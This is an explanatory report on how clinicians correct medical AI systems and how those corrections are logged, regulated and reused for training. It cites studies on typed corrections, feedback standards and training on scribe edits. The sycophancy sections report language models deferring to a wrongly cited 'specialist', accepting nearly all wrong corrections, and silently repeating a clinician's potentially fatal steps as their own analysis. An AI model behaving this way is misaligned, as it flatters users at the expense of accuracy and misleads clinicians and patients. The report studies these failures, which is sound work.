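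Feedback stored as text outside the model can still affect answers where it isn't relevant. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants bring up stored facts about a user when they shouldn't, adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%. More elaborate systems tended to do worse.

A model can also ignore a stored correction. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a text with one outdated fact and a correction beside it. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction about a third of the time. It did so 92% of the time when the correction repeated the question it answered, but it also adopted a false value in the same format 88% of the time. A model may therefore ignore a valid correction because of its wording, and it is likely to accept a mistake that is worded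 well. FD-SCoPE's programs avoid the problem of ignored corrections because ordinary code runs them, whatever their wording.

### Withdrawing a bad correction

If a clinician notices the anti-VEGF error, an engineer can find the program responsible, read it, and delete it or restrict it to its own family without changing the other 23 programs. CB2M's memory of corrected images has the same advantage.

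CARF has no such option for a single note, because its training adjusted 68.8 million added parameters and each of the 1,346 notes may have influenced any of them. The original model's weights stayed frozen, so an engineer can remove all the added parameters but can't remove only the effect of one expert's mistake.

Retraining without the bad note would take only about 1.6 hours on one graphics processor, but working out which note caused the problem is harder. Retraining could also change decisions on unrelated articles. As Agarwal and colleagues increased the number of notes from 100 to 500 and then to 1,346, the number of ineligible studies let through rose from 108 to 137 and then fell to 119.

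Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change, including a model's reasoning and safety behaviour, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out. Mixing some of the original training data into the new data greatly reduces this damage, but a hospital that buys a model may not have the original data.

Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small set of added weights for each piece of feedback, then combined two sets by adding them together. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as separate models did, with no increase in unwanted changes. A hospital that stored corrections this way could remove one without retraining the rest, but its clinicians still couldn't read what each set of weights does. The experiment combined only two pieces of feedback at a time, far fewer than the 1,346 notes in CARF.

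## Correcting a language model in words during a clinical case

When a doctor types a correction into a chat with a language model, the software adds her message to the context, the text that the model takes as input, after the patient's details and the model's first answer. The model then generates a new answer from all of this text. Its weights don't change, so the correction won't affect new chats unless the software saves it or the developers later train on it.

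The effect of a typed correction is hard to predict. Deleting "new shadow" from the pneumonia program lowers the total by exactly 2, but typing "that shadow is an old scar" to a language model may change the diagnosis, leave it unchanged, or also alter the recommended drugs and tests. In the tests of IDEA, written feedback repaired 12% of errors, while editing the weights repaired 38%. A hospital patient also needs many decisions over several days, and correcting one can affect later ones.

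### Correcting the first error in a hospital stay

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested what happens to those later decisions. They used 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American cardiology admissions from the MIMIC-IV research database, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark. They divided each case into checkpoints, usually one for each day that brought new results. At each checkpoint, an AI system received the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, but not the treating doctors' opinions. It had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital.

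The researchers rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3 and called a rating of 2 or more "potentially unsafe". The systems treated no real patients, so the rating describes what could foreseeably happen if somebody followed the decision. On the Chinese admissions, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

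For the correction experiment, the researchers froze each run at the first decision that a language model judge had found seriously wrong. They restarted the same system from that point four times, varying the feedback. One version received no feedback, and another received only a rejection and an instruction to reconsider. A third received a structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reasons for it, listed acceptable next steps and retracted any false facts. The last received the same content as ordinary prose. Each version then continued through the next two checkpoints as new evidence arrived.

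The judge model rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as clinicians did, so the main results use human ratings. Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds, working in groups of three, reviewed 150 of these first errors, 50 from each source. They rated the four continuations without knowing which feedback had produced each one, and read the correction only after locking their ratings. When the three disagreed widely, a senior physician decided.

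| Feedback after the first error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | Defensible recovery | New potentially unsafe problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | not reported | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |
| Same content as prose | 72.6% | not reported | not reported |

In a defensible recovery, the error was gone by the next checkpoint, and the decision there was at least defensible and contained nothing potentially unsafe. The last column counts only problems unrelated to the original error that appeared at either of the next two checkpoints.

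Rejecting an answer without saying what was wrong fixed hardly more errors than giving no feedback. A hospital that gives its doctors only a "reject" button should therefore expect little improvement in the next answer. The layout of the correction made almost no difference.

A language model, not doctors, wrote the corrections in this experiment, using the evidence available at the time of the error and the judge's description of what was wrong. The annotators considered 72.0% of the corrections clinically valid, and they confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In those 84 cases, the rate of defensible recovery was still 36 percentage points higher after structured corrections than after bare rejections, compared with 41 points higher across all 150.

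Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In a pilot study, all ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it was potentially unsafe, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the evidence changes after a correction

New problems followed structured corrections more often than bare rejections, by 10.5 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 19.1. Bare rejections were still not safer overall. After a structured correction, 39.6% of cases had the error repaired, a defensible next decision and no new unsafe problem at either checkpoint. In another 21.4%, the error was repaired but a new potentially unsafe problem followed. After a bare rejection, at most 15.0% of cases could have recovered without a new unsafe problem, because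 only 15.0% reached a defensible recovery at all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the system carries a correction forward after the evidence has changed. In an invented example, a system fails to recommend a blood thinner for a man with chest pain and signs of a heart attack. His doctor types that he needs heparin, and the system adds it. By the next morning he is passing black stools and his blood count has dropped, which suggests bleeding in the gut. The correction was right when the doctor made it, but a system that keeps recommending heparin without checking the new results could make the bleeding worse.

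Some of the evidence fits this account. After a structured correction, 21.0% of the new unsafe problems were claims that the evidence at the new checkpoint didn't support, compared with 13.0% after a bare rejection. The annotators judged that only 9.0% of the corrections introduced a risk themselves, so the corrections seldom caused the new problems.

By those percentages, unsupported claims make up roughly 6 problems per 100 structured corrections and 3 per 100 bare rejections. Even if all the extra claims came from outdated corrections, this account would explain only about a third of the 10.5-point gap. The researchers say that explaining the rest will require tracing each unsafe recommendation back to the text that prompted it.

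ArgEval drops an argument when its condition fails, but a typed correction has no such mechanism. The doctor could write "give heparin unless he starts bleeding", but the system would still have to apply the exception when the results came in. Chen and colleagues leave open how to revise a correction when the facts it was based on change.

### Telling the model what the doctor thinks

Doctors can also influence a model before it gives its first answer, by typing their own view along with the patient's details. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions.

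Each version worked on each case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received sensible next steps and a list of possible diagnoses from an expert, and the list included the right diagnosis. In the third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. The researchers instructed the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

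The expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis in all 21 versions, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The flawed input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the largest drop, at 29.8 points. The flawed list only left out the right diagnosis, with no argument for any particular wrong one. Even so, the model sometimes failed to name a diagnosis it had found without help.

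The two averages aren't directly comparable, because a model in the expert condition could score a point by copying the doctor's list, which contained the answer. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. Copying did increase. The share of the models' answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's list rose from 65.8% before they received it to 93.5% afterwards.

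The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians used World Health Organization categories to rate the harm that each of the inexperienced clinician's steps could do. The average model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%. The model presents such a step as part of its own analysis, so the doctor may mistake it for independent support for a plan she typed in.

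Combining several doctors' opinions seems to help. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues gave language models physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on the study, reports that pooled lists from several physicians made the models more likely to name the right diagnosis and to put it first. A single physician's list sometimes improved one model's performance and sometimes made it worse.

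Copying could explain part of this result too. If five doctors each have a 50% chance of listing the right diagnosis, and they miss it independently, the chance that it appears on the pooled list is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real doctors tend to miss the same rare diseases, so pooling would help less.

### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it adjusts its answers to a user's beliefs or preferences at the expense of accuracy. Training that rewards highly rated answers may be part of the cause, since people often like to hear that they are right. Lopez and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what they call content steering, the silent copying in their own study. A doctor can notice explicit agreement in a model's reply, but may not notice that an item on the model's list came from her own message.

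In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested five chatbots on 200 dental and jaw cases, half of them with images. They presented each case once without a hint, once with a sentence saying the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and once with a sentence attributing that diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. They opened a new session and cleared the history each time so that no answer could affect another.

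The chatbots were right in 58.8% of cases without a hint, but in only 35.5% when a "specialist" suggested a wrong diagnosis. The odds that a chatbot would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when the hint came from the specialist as when it was anonymous, although the specialist offered no additional evidence. In the specialist condition, the chatbots' stated confidence averaged 76.7% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a doctor could not have used it to tell which answers to distrust.

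The specialist in this experiment was always wrong. Real specialists are probably right more than 58.8% of the time, so deferring to them would often make a chatbot more accurate. To tell deference from good judgment, a test must also include cases in which the expert is right. The researchers also left the chatbots' extended reasoning modes off and asked each question only once.

Estimates of sycophancy vary widely with the method. Geduk and colleagues cite one study of clinical scenarios that found it in 7.1% of cases and another, covering medicine and mathematics, that found it in 58.19%. In the first study, the models gave way most often to users presented as vulnerable, such as a medical student, rather than to figures of authority.

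### Models that accept every correction

Lopez and colleagues tested both valid and invalid corrections. They asked each model to choose a final diagnosis. If the choice was wrong, a simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and if it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time, but it also gave up a right one 97.0% of the time. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 rarely gave up a right diagnosis but also rejected most valid corrections.

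The last two columns below apply these rates to 100 invented disagreements in which either the doctor or the model is right each time.

| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction | Right answers if the doctor is right in 70 | Right answers if the doctor is right in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 71 | 32 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 77 | 64 |
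| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 47 | 74 |

A model that accepted every correction would be right exactly as often as the doctor, 70 times with the better doctor and 30 times with the worse one. GPT-4o comes very close to this. When it disagrees with the doctor, it adds almost nothing to her judgment, though its agreement may make her more confident. GPT-5 without reasoning does better than either doctor because it accepts right corrections much more often than wrong ones. With reasoning it is even more selective, but it accepts so few corrections that it misses most of the better doctor's right ones.

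How a doctor should phrase a correction also depends on the model. Adding supporting reasons to a wrong diagnosis raised GPT-5's acceptance rate, without reasoning, from 16.5% to 45.7%. It lowered the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 73.9% to 42.9%. Perhaps the reasons gave Claude something to criticize, but the experiment can't show why. The arguments were short and polished, and newer models may respond differently to corrections with or without reasons.

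### Recording two first opinions

The simplest safeguard is to record the doctor's opinion and the model's before either has access to the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a system like this and tested it with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that listed their agreements and disagreements and commented on each. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports an average accuracy of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either workflow.

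A clinician's opinion can influence a language model's answer even when the model is told to think independently. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o clinicians' lists from this trial, again telling it to do its own analysis. The share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. The software therefore has to generate and save the model's first answer before adding the doctor's text to the context. It should also save the doctor's answer before displaying the model's, because AI advice can mislead doctors too.

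Telling a language model that the clinician is unsure can limit the damage from wrong input. Lopez and colleagues preceded the clinician's input with a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. In GPT-5 without reasoning, flawed input had cut the share of answers containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement eliminated that drop while preserving the benefit of expert input. But neither this statement nor a prompt describing the user as inexperienced reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

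Software can also run the same case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the average model repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. It takes 20 times as much computing and works only when the model repeats the error inconsistently. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, so the filter would have kept them.

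## How hospitals record clinicians' responses to AI output

Researchers running a trial can require every doctor to give an opinion before and after seeing the AI's. In routine care, a hospital has only what its software saves automatically and what its doctors take the time to enter. PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running AI models on medical images, collects both. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian sites. Most of the paper's figures come from the Montreal Heart Institute.

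### What PACS-AI stores

At the institute, three models analyze coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. One of them, CathEF, estimates the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. For every run, PACS-AI stores the input, the output, the exact model version, the start time, the duration, the outcome, and whether the run was started automatically or by a person. If a model did not run, PACS-AI logs the reason and distinguishes skips, caused for example by an unsupported view, from failures, caused for example by a lack of memory.

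Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, 92 of 607 runs failed, all because the imaging study contained no diagnostic angiogram for the model to analyze. Without the stored reason, an evaluator could mistake these failures for faults in the models.

In PACS-AI, doctors can rate any output as positive or negative, and a negative rating opens a fixed list of reasons. The feedback form also has fields for a corrected label, a reason for uncertainty, the image quality and what the doctor did next. When a model draws an outline on an image, the system logs the doctor's changes to the outline along with the model version.

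In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, the institute collected 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive. The 140 negative ratings gave these reasons:

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

More than a quarter of the negative ratings were about wording or speed, so a negative rating doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

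PACS-AI compares the approval rate with an adjustable threshold that triggers a re-examination. Kadoury and colleagues do not report what value the institute uses. They warn that approval rates are a biased measure of accuracy, because doctors look more often at cases that the software has flagged or in which they disagree with it.

### Why silence is not agreement

The 638 ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports the models returned, which implies about 4,280 reports, about 3,640 of them unrated. Even if every rating was correct, the share of good reports could be anywhere from 12%, if all the unrated ones were bad, to 97%, if they were all good. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range.

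Doctors probably never opened many of the unrated reports. The three models processed 413 angiogram studies in about seven weeks, or roughly 260 a month. Doctors consulted a model's result in only about 110 procedures a month, even after six months of use. Doctors who opened a report and disagreed with it may also have been too busy to say so.

### 107 comments on an AI scribe

Canvas Medical, a company that makes electronic health records, collects free-text comments instead of ratings. Its AI agent, Hyperscribe, converts the audio of a consultation into chart entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), co-written by company staff, analyzes 107 comments that clinicians left between September and December 2025.

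The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was about faulty or incomplete chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Another 22 comments were about the controls for pausing and stopping a recording, and 18 were about notes with too much or too little detail. Eight were about the software confusing the speakers. In one case, a patient described her father's psychiatric problems and the software recorded them as hers. Twenty-six comments were positive.

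Hyperscribe saves each intermediate step, so engineers could trace the error about the father to the step that turns a transcript into instructions. They rewrote the prompt for that step to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. They also changed how the software detects instructions, let users specify their preferred note style, and redesigned the recording controls. For some complaints, the team concluded that the software was working as designed and explained this to the user instead of changing it.

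Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process of finding and fixing faults works. But the share of error reports also depends on how many other comments people write, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If clinicians sent 11 error reports in each of two months, but the number of other comments rose from 3 to 26, the share of error reports would fall from 79% to 30%.

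The published percentages would fit as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the real numbers may be about that small. Clinicians can report only the errors they notice, and they may stop reporting a fault they have learned to work around. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent the most engaged users.

The company also scored seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 test cases, using criteria written for each case. The median score was 84.0% for the original version and 83.9%, 83.6% and 83.3% for three versions with changes to the prompts, the data format and the detection of instructions. It rose to 94.7% when the team switched to newer language models. The engineering changes did not raise the median score, but some may still have helped clinicians. Better recording controls, for example, wouldn't affect a score based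 on the finished note.

### A standard message for accepted and overridden advice

A hospital that uses software from several companies needs their logs in a common format. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a technical standard for connecting health records to decision-support software. When a doctor opens a chart or signs an order, the record system calls the software, which returns its advice as one or more "cards". The record system can then send back a feedback message with these fields:

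| Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Identifier of the card | Yes |
| Outcome | "Accepted" or "overridden" | Yes |
| Accepted suggestions | Identifiers of the suggestions the doctor accepted | If the outcome is "accepted" |
| Override reason | A reason from a list, a typed comment, or both | No |
| Time | When the doctor acted | Yes |

The feedback message has no "modified" outcome. If a doctor accepts a recommended drug and later halves the dose, the message records only that she accepted it. Giving a reason for an override is optional, so the software company may never learn that the patient refused the drug, one of the standard's example reasons.

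If the doctor ignores a card, the record system sends no message, partly because she may still act on the card later. A company that used only the messages might count 90 acceptances and 10 overrides and report a 90% acceptance rate, even if doctors had ignored another 900 cards.

### A standard record for findings on images

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that helps medical systems exchange data, has published a more detailed format for radiology. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), still a trial version, gives each finding one of six statuses: accepted, modified, rejected, added, unassessed or unable to assess. "Added" means the reviewer entered a finding the AI had missed.

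In one of IHE's examples, a program reports three findings. The reviewer accepts one, modifies one, rejects one and adds a fourth. The software creates a new report with the three confirmed findings and hides the original from routine use, but authorized users can still retrieve it. A separate record lists the status of all four findings and identifies the reviewer. It also states whether the assessment came from one person, several people, or an automatic comparison with a radiologist's report, but it has no field for the reasons behind the assessment.

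The format can still produce misleading statistics. IHE defines the "prevalence of correct results" as accepted findings divided by the sum of accepted and modified findings, which leaves out rejected findings. If a program marks ten lung nodules and the radiologist accepts five and rejects five, the result is 5/5, or 100%. IHE also describes the positive predictive value, which counts rejected findings as false positives and gives 5/10, or 50%.

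When a hospital uses the format to monitor performance, reviewers must document every incorrect finding, and the software can treat the rest as accepted. This works if the reviewer has checked every finding. Otherwise, skipped findings count as correct, even though the format has an "unassessed" status for them.

### A complete log entry

The entry below is for the invented pneumonia case, in which a doctor recognised a "new" shadow as an old scar. It adds an opinion she recorded before the program showed its prediction.

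| Field | Entry | What an evaluator can't learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Chest X-ray and blood results available at 14:10 | What information the program had, and whether a newer version would do better on the same case |
| Model version | Version 3.2 | Which version made the error, and whether an update has fixed it |
| Evidence shown | 73% chance of pneumonia; fever, new shadow and raised white cell count; outline of the shadow | What the doctor was responding to |
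| Expert's first view | Pneumonia likely | Whether she changed her mind after seeing the output |
| Correction | "New shadow" changed to absent; re-prediction 27% | Which part of the output she thought was wrong |
| Reason | Same mark on an X-ray from two years ago | Whether the correction should apply to other patients |
| Final decision | No antibiotics; CT scan this evening | Whether she acted on the corrected prediction |
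| Later confirmed outcome | CT shows a scar and no pneumonia | Whether she was right |

Her first view shows that she and the program initially made the same mistake. Without it, an evaluator might assume that she was right from the start. The log still can't prove that the program helped her. The outline may have drawn her attention to the shadow, or she may have opened the old X-ray out of habit.

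The model's version number isn't always enough to reproduce a prediction. Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model gave different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common software library for AI. They now package each model with its software and ten test examinations, so every hospital can check that it gets the expected output.

Neither the CDS Hooks message nor the IHE record has a field for the doctor's first view or the patient's later outcome, and the feedback fields that Kadoury and colleagues list for PACS-AI include neither. A hospital can often add the outcome by linking the log to later tests. To evaluate CathEF, researchers compared its estimates for 207 patients with heart ultrasounds made within seven days. The model performed worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later, perhaps because some patients' hearts had changed in the meantime.

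Hospitals can link a logged response to a later test result only if the patient has another test. If the doctor and the program both miss a pneumonia and the patient goes home without a scan, their error may never appear in the log. Corrected cases are more likely to lead to further tests, so an evaluation based only on confirmed outcomes can overlook errors that nobody suspected.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

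The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices that use AI and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

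Article 14 requires that a system's design let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. A hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. If the pneumonia program's mistaken prediction led a doctor to write "pneumonia" in a patient's record, and the program later trained on that record, it would learn its own mistake as if it were the truth. The risk is greater when developers train on logged edits without checking them against outcomes.

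These articles don't require a hospital to record a doctor's first view, her reason for a correction or the patient's outcome. Six months may also be too short to find out whether a prediction was right, for example if it missed a slow-growing cancer.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the law firm Cuatrecasas summarizes the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for judges, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

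The rules for medical devices may change again before then. The amended AI Act allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical-device law and change the AI Act's list of product laws.

The European Union already requires organisations to take measures that help staff who work with AI understand it. The original Act was stricter and required organisations to ensure that these staff understood it well enough. Staff training also affects the quality of a hospital's log. Kadoury and colleagues say that clinicians need to know a model's intended use and limits for their feedback to be meaningful.

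## Training models on clinicians' edits

Doctors at the Montreal Heart Institute left most AI reports unrated. AI scribes collect much more feedback because a clinician has to review each draft note before signing it. The signed note seems to show what the model should have written in its draft.

But the signed note can contain information the model had no access to. In the pneumonia example, a model trained on the doctor's correction but not given the earlier X-ray would learn to call some shadows old scars without evidence. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimated how common such edits are and tested how training on them affects models.

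All six authors have ties to Abridge, a company that sells AI scribes, and Jeong and Byun did the work as interns there. The real edits they analyzed are proprietary, so outsiders can't check that part of the study.

### Sorting edits by what a model can learn from them

Jeong and colleagues first split each revision into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change to the text made for a single reason. A doctor who names a drug and turns the paragraph into bullet points in one pass has made two atomic edits.

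They then sort each edit in three ways. A clinical edit changes the medical content, while a non-clinical one changes only the style or layout. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded if it depends on something outside that input. An edit is general ("global" in the paper) if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits. The table applies these distinctions to invented edits to a note drafted from a recorded visit.

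| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics" becomes "doxycycline", which the doctor named during the visit | Yes | Yes | General |
| Adds an oxygen level that the doctor read off a monitor but never said aloud | Yes | No | General |
| Corrects a misspelled word | No | Does not apply | General |
| Turns a paragraph into bullet points | No | Does not apply | Personal |

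An ungrounded edit can be accurate, as the oxygen level is, but still make a bad training example. The model can't work out the oxygen level from the recording, so training on the edit rewards the model for making up a number.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers used 30,000 patient visits from a scribe used at several US institutions between 2023 and 2026. A language model flagged ungrounded edits in 57% of the notes. One researcher then checked 20 notes by hand and found 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate that 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80) contain ungrounded edits.

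Only 20 notes were checked, so the share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the language model missed. Even at the low end, a third of the notes would contain at least one edit that could teach a model to invent facts.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

For the training experiment, the researchers simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, using 5,821 admissions from the public MIMIC-III database. Three small open models each used the earlier notes to draft the part of the summary that recounts the patient's stay. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable.

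The simulated clinicians were unusually thorough, though. Their edits lengthened the Qwen model's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. A busy doctor would probably change much less.

GPT-5.5 also served as the tagger, which lists and classifies the atomic edits in each summary. To filter the training data, the researchers undid every edit the tagger had marked as ungrounded. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the raw edited summaries and another on the filtered ones.

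The table shows two of their measures. The match score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the medical terms in a model's summary overlap with those in the clinician's, after removal of details that the earlier notes didn't support. The accuracy rating, from 1 to 5, measures how faithful the model's summary is to those notes.

| Model | Measure | Before training | After raw edits | After filtered edits |
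|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | Match | 0.229 | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| | Accuracy | 2.32 | 2.14 | 3.16 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Match | 0.253 | 0.380 | 0.371 |
| | Accuracy | 3.39 | 1.94 | 3.32 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Match | 0.290 | 0.363 | chart only |
| | Accuracy | 2.92 | 1.95 | chart only |

Training on raw edits brought all three models' summaries closer to what clinicians write but made them less faithful to the record. Before training, the notes supported 90% of the claims in Qwen's summaries. After training on raw edits, the notes supported only 75%, and the summaries were more than twice as long, so a doctor would have had many more false or unsupported statements to find. With filtered edits, the notes supported 88%. Llama also kept most of its faithfulness when trained on filtered edits.

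Removing half of the ungrounded edits from Qwen's training data raised its accuracy rating from 1.94 to 2.40, and removing three quarters raised it to 2.72. The match score stayed between 0.37 and 0.38, so those edits had added little. Training on summaries that clinicians wrote themselves, without an AI draft, also made all three models less faithful. The loss of faithfulness therefore comes from clinicians using information the model doesn't have, whether they edit a draft or write from scratch.

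Eight nurse practitioners evaluated the trained models' summaries of ten admissions. For each admission, three of them compared these summaries with the original model's and judged which was better grounded in the notes.

| Training data | Better grounded than the original | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

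The original model was better grounded than the raw-trained one in eight of the ten admissions, but a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in nine even if raw training made no difference. The automatic scores are stronger evidence because they show an effect in the same direction for all three models.

### How reliable the tagger is

The tagger made many mistakes. It agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time on whether an edit was grounded, depending on which model wrote the draft, and in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit was clinical. It agreed in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit was general or personal, which is about the rate expected by chance. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

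This may explain why also removing personal edits brought little benefit. For Qwen and Llama, removing both kinds of edits gave the best faithfulness scores, but match scores improved more when the researchers removed only ungrounded edits. Some of the "personal" edits were probably useful corrections.

The edits may also have been easier for GPT-5.5 to sort because it had written them. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, the accuracy rating was 2.68 for Gemma and 2.85 for Qwen. Both ratings were higher than those from training on raw edits, but Qwen's was still well below its original 3.39.

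Nobody has yet reported the same test on real edits. A company that tries it should also use the ungrounded edits to find out what the software lacks. For example, if doctors keep adding results from the same blood test by hand, engineers can connect the scribe to the laboratory system.

### Accepted errors that become labels

Filtering can't catch an error that the clinician leaves in, because an accepted mistake produces no edit to tag. If the hospital treats every signed record as correct, the mistake goes back into training as the right answer, a problem called label contamination.

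Suppose a model classifies 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Clinicians correct 600 of the errors, accept the other 400, and leave all the right answers unchanged. The hospital stores all 10,000 results as confirmed labels, so 4% of them are wrong. The table shows how three models would score on these cases.

| Model | Score against the stored labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 90% |
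| New model that reproduces every stored label | 100% | 96% |
| Perfect model | 96% | 100% |

Scoring models against the stored labels makes the original model look better than it is and ranks a flawed copy above a perfect model. A developer who used these scores to choose between versions would choose the flawed copy.

The new model is still an improvement, from 90% to 96%. But clinicians will probably catch far fewer than 60% of its 400 errors, because they have already missed these errors once. If they did catch 60% again, only 160 would remain after the next round, and contamination would shrink with every update.

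Accepted errors may also cluster in one group of patients. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients have an old scar in the lung, and all 400 accepted errors are cases where such a scar was labeled pneumonia. Then 80% of the labels for patients with scars are wrong, and the new model will learn to label these scars as pneumonia.

### Simulations of repeated updates

Researchers simulated this kind of loop before language models came into clinical use. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a case in which a program wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, and the doctors trust it and switch to palliative care. The patient then dies, so the record shows the prediction as correct.

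A simulation used 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. For each new round of training, it labeled every survivor whom the model had predicted would die as a death. Without these errors, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only once, on the earliest data, but with them it did worse.

In another run, the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model predicted would die) started at 20% and rose with each update, while the AUC hardly changed. If everyone's predicted risk rises together, the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, stays the same, but more survivors cross the threshold for predicting death. A hospital that tracks only the AUC would miss the increase. The rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians were sceptical of the model, and also when each update included the original training data.

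In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal the feedback loop. In such a trial, the model runs but clinicians don't see its output, so its predictions can't corrupt the labels.

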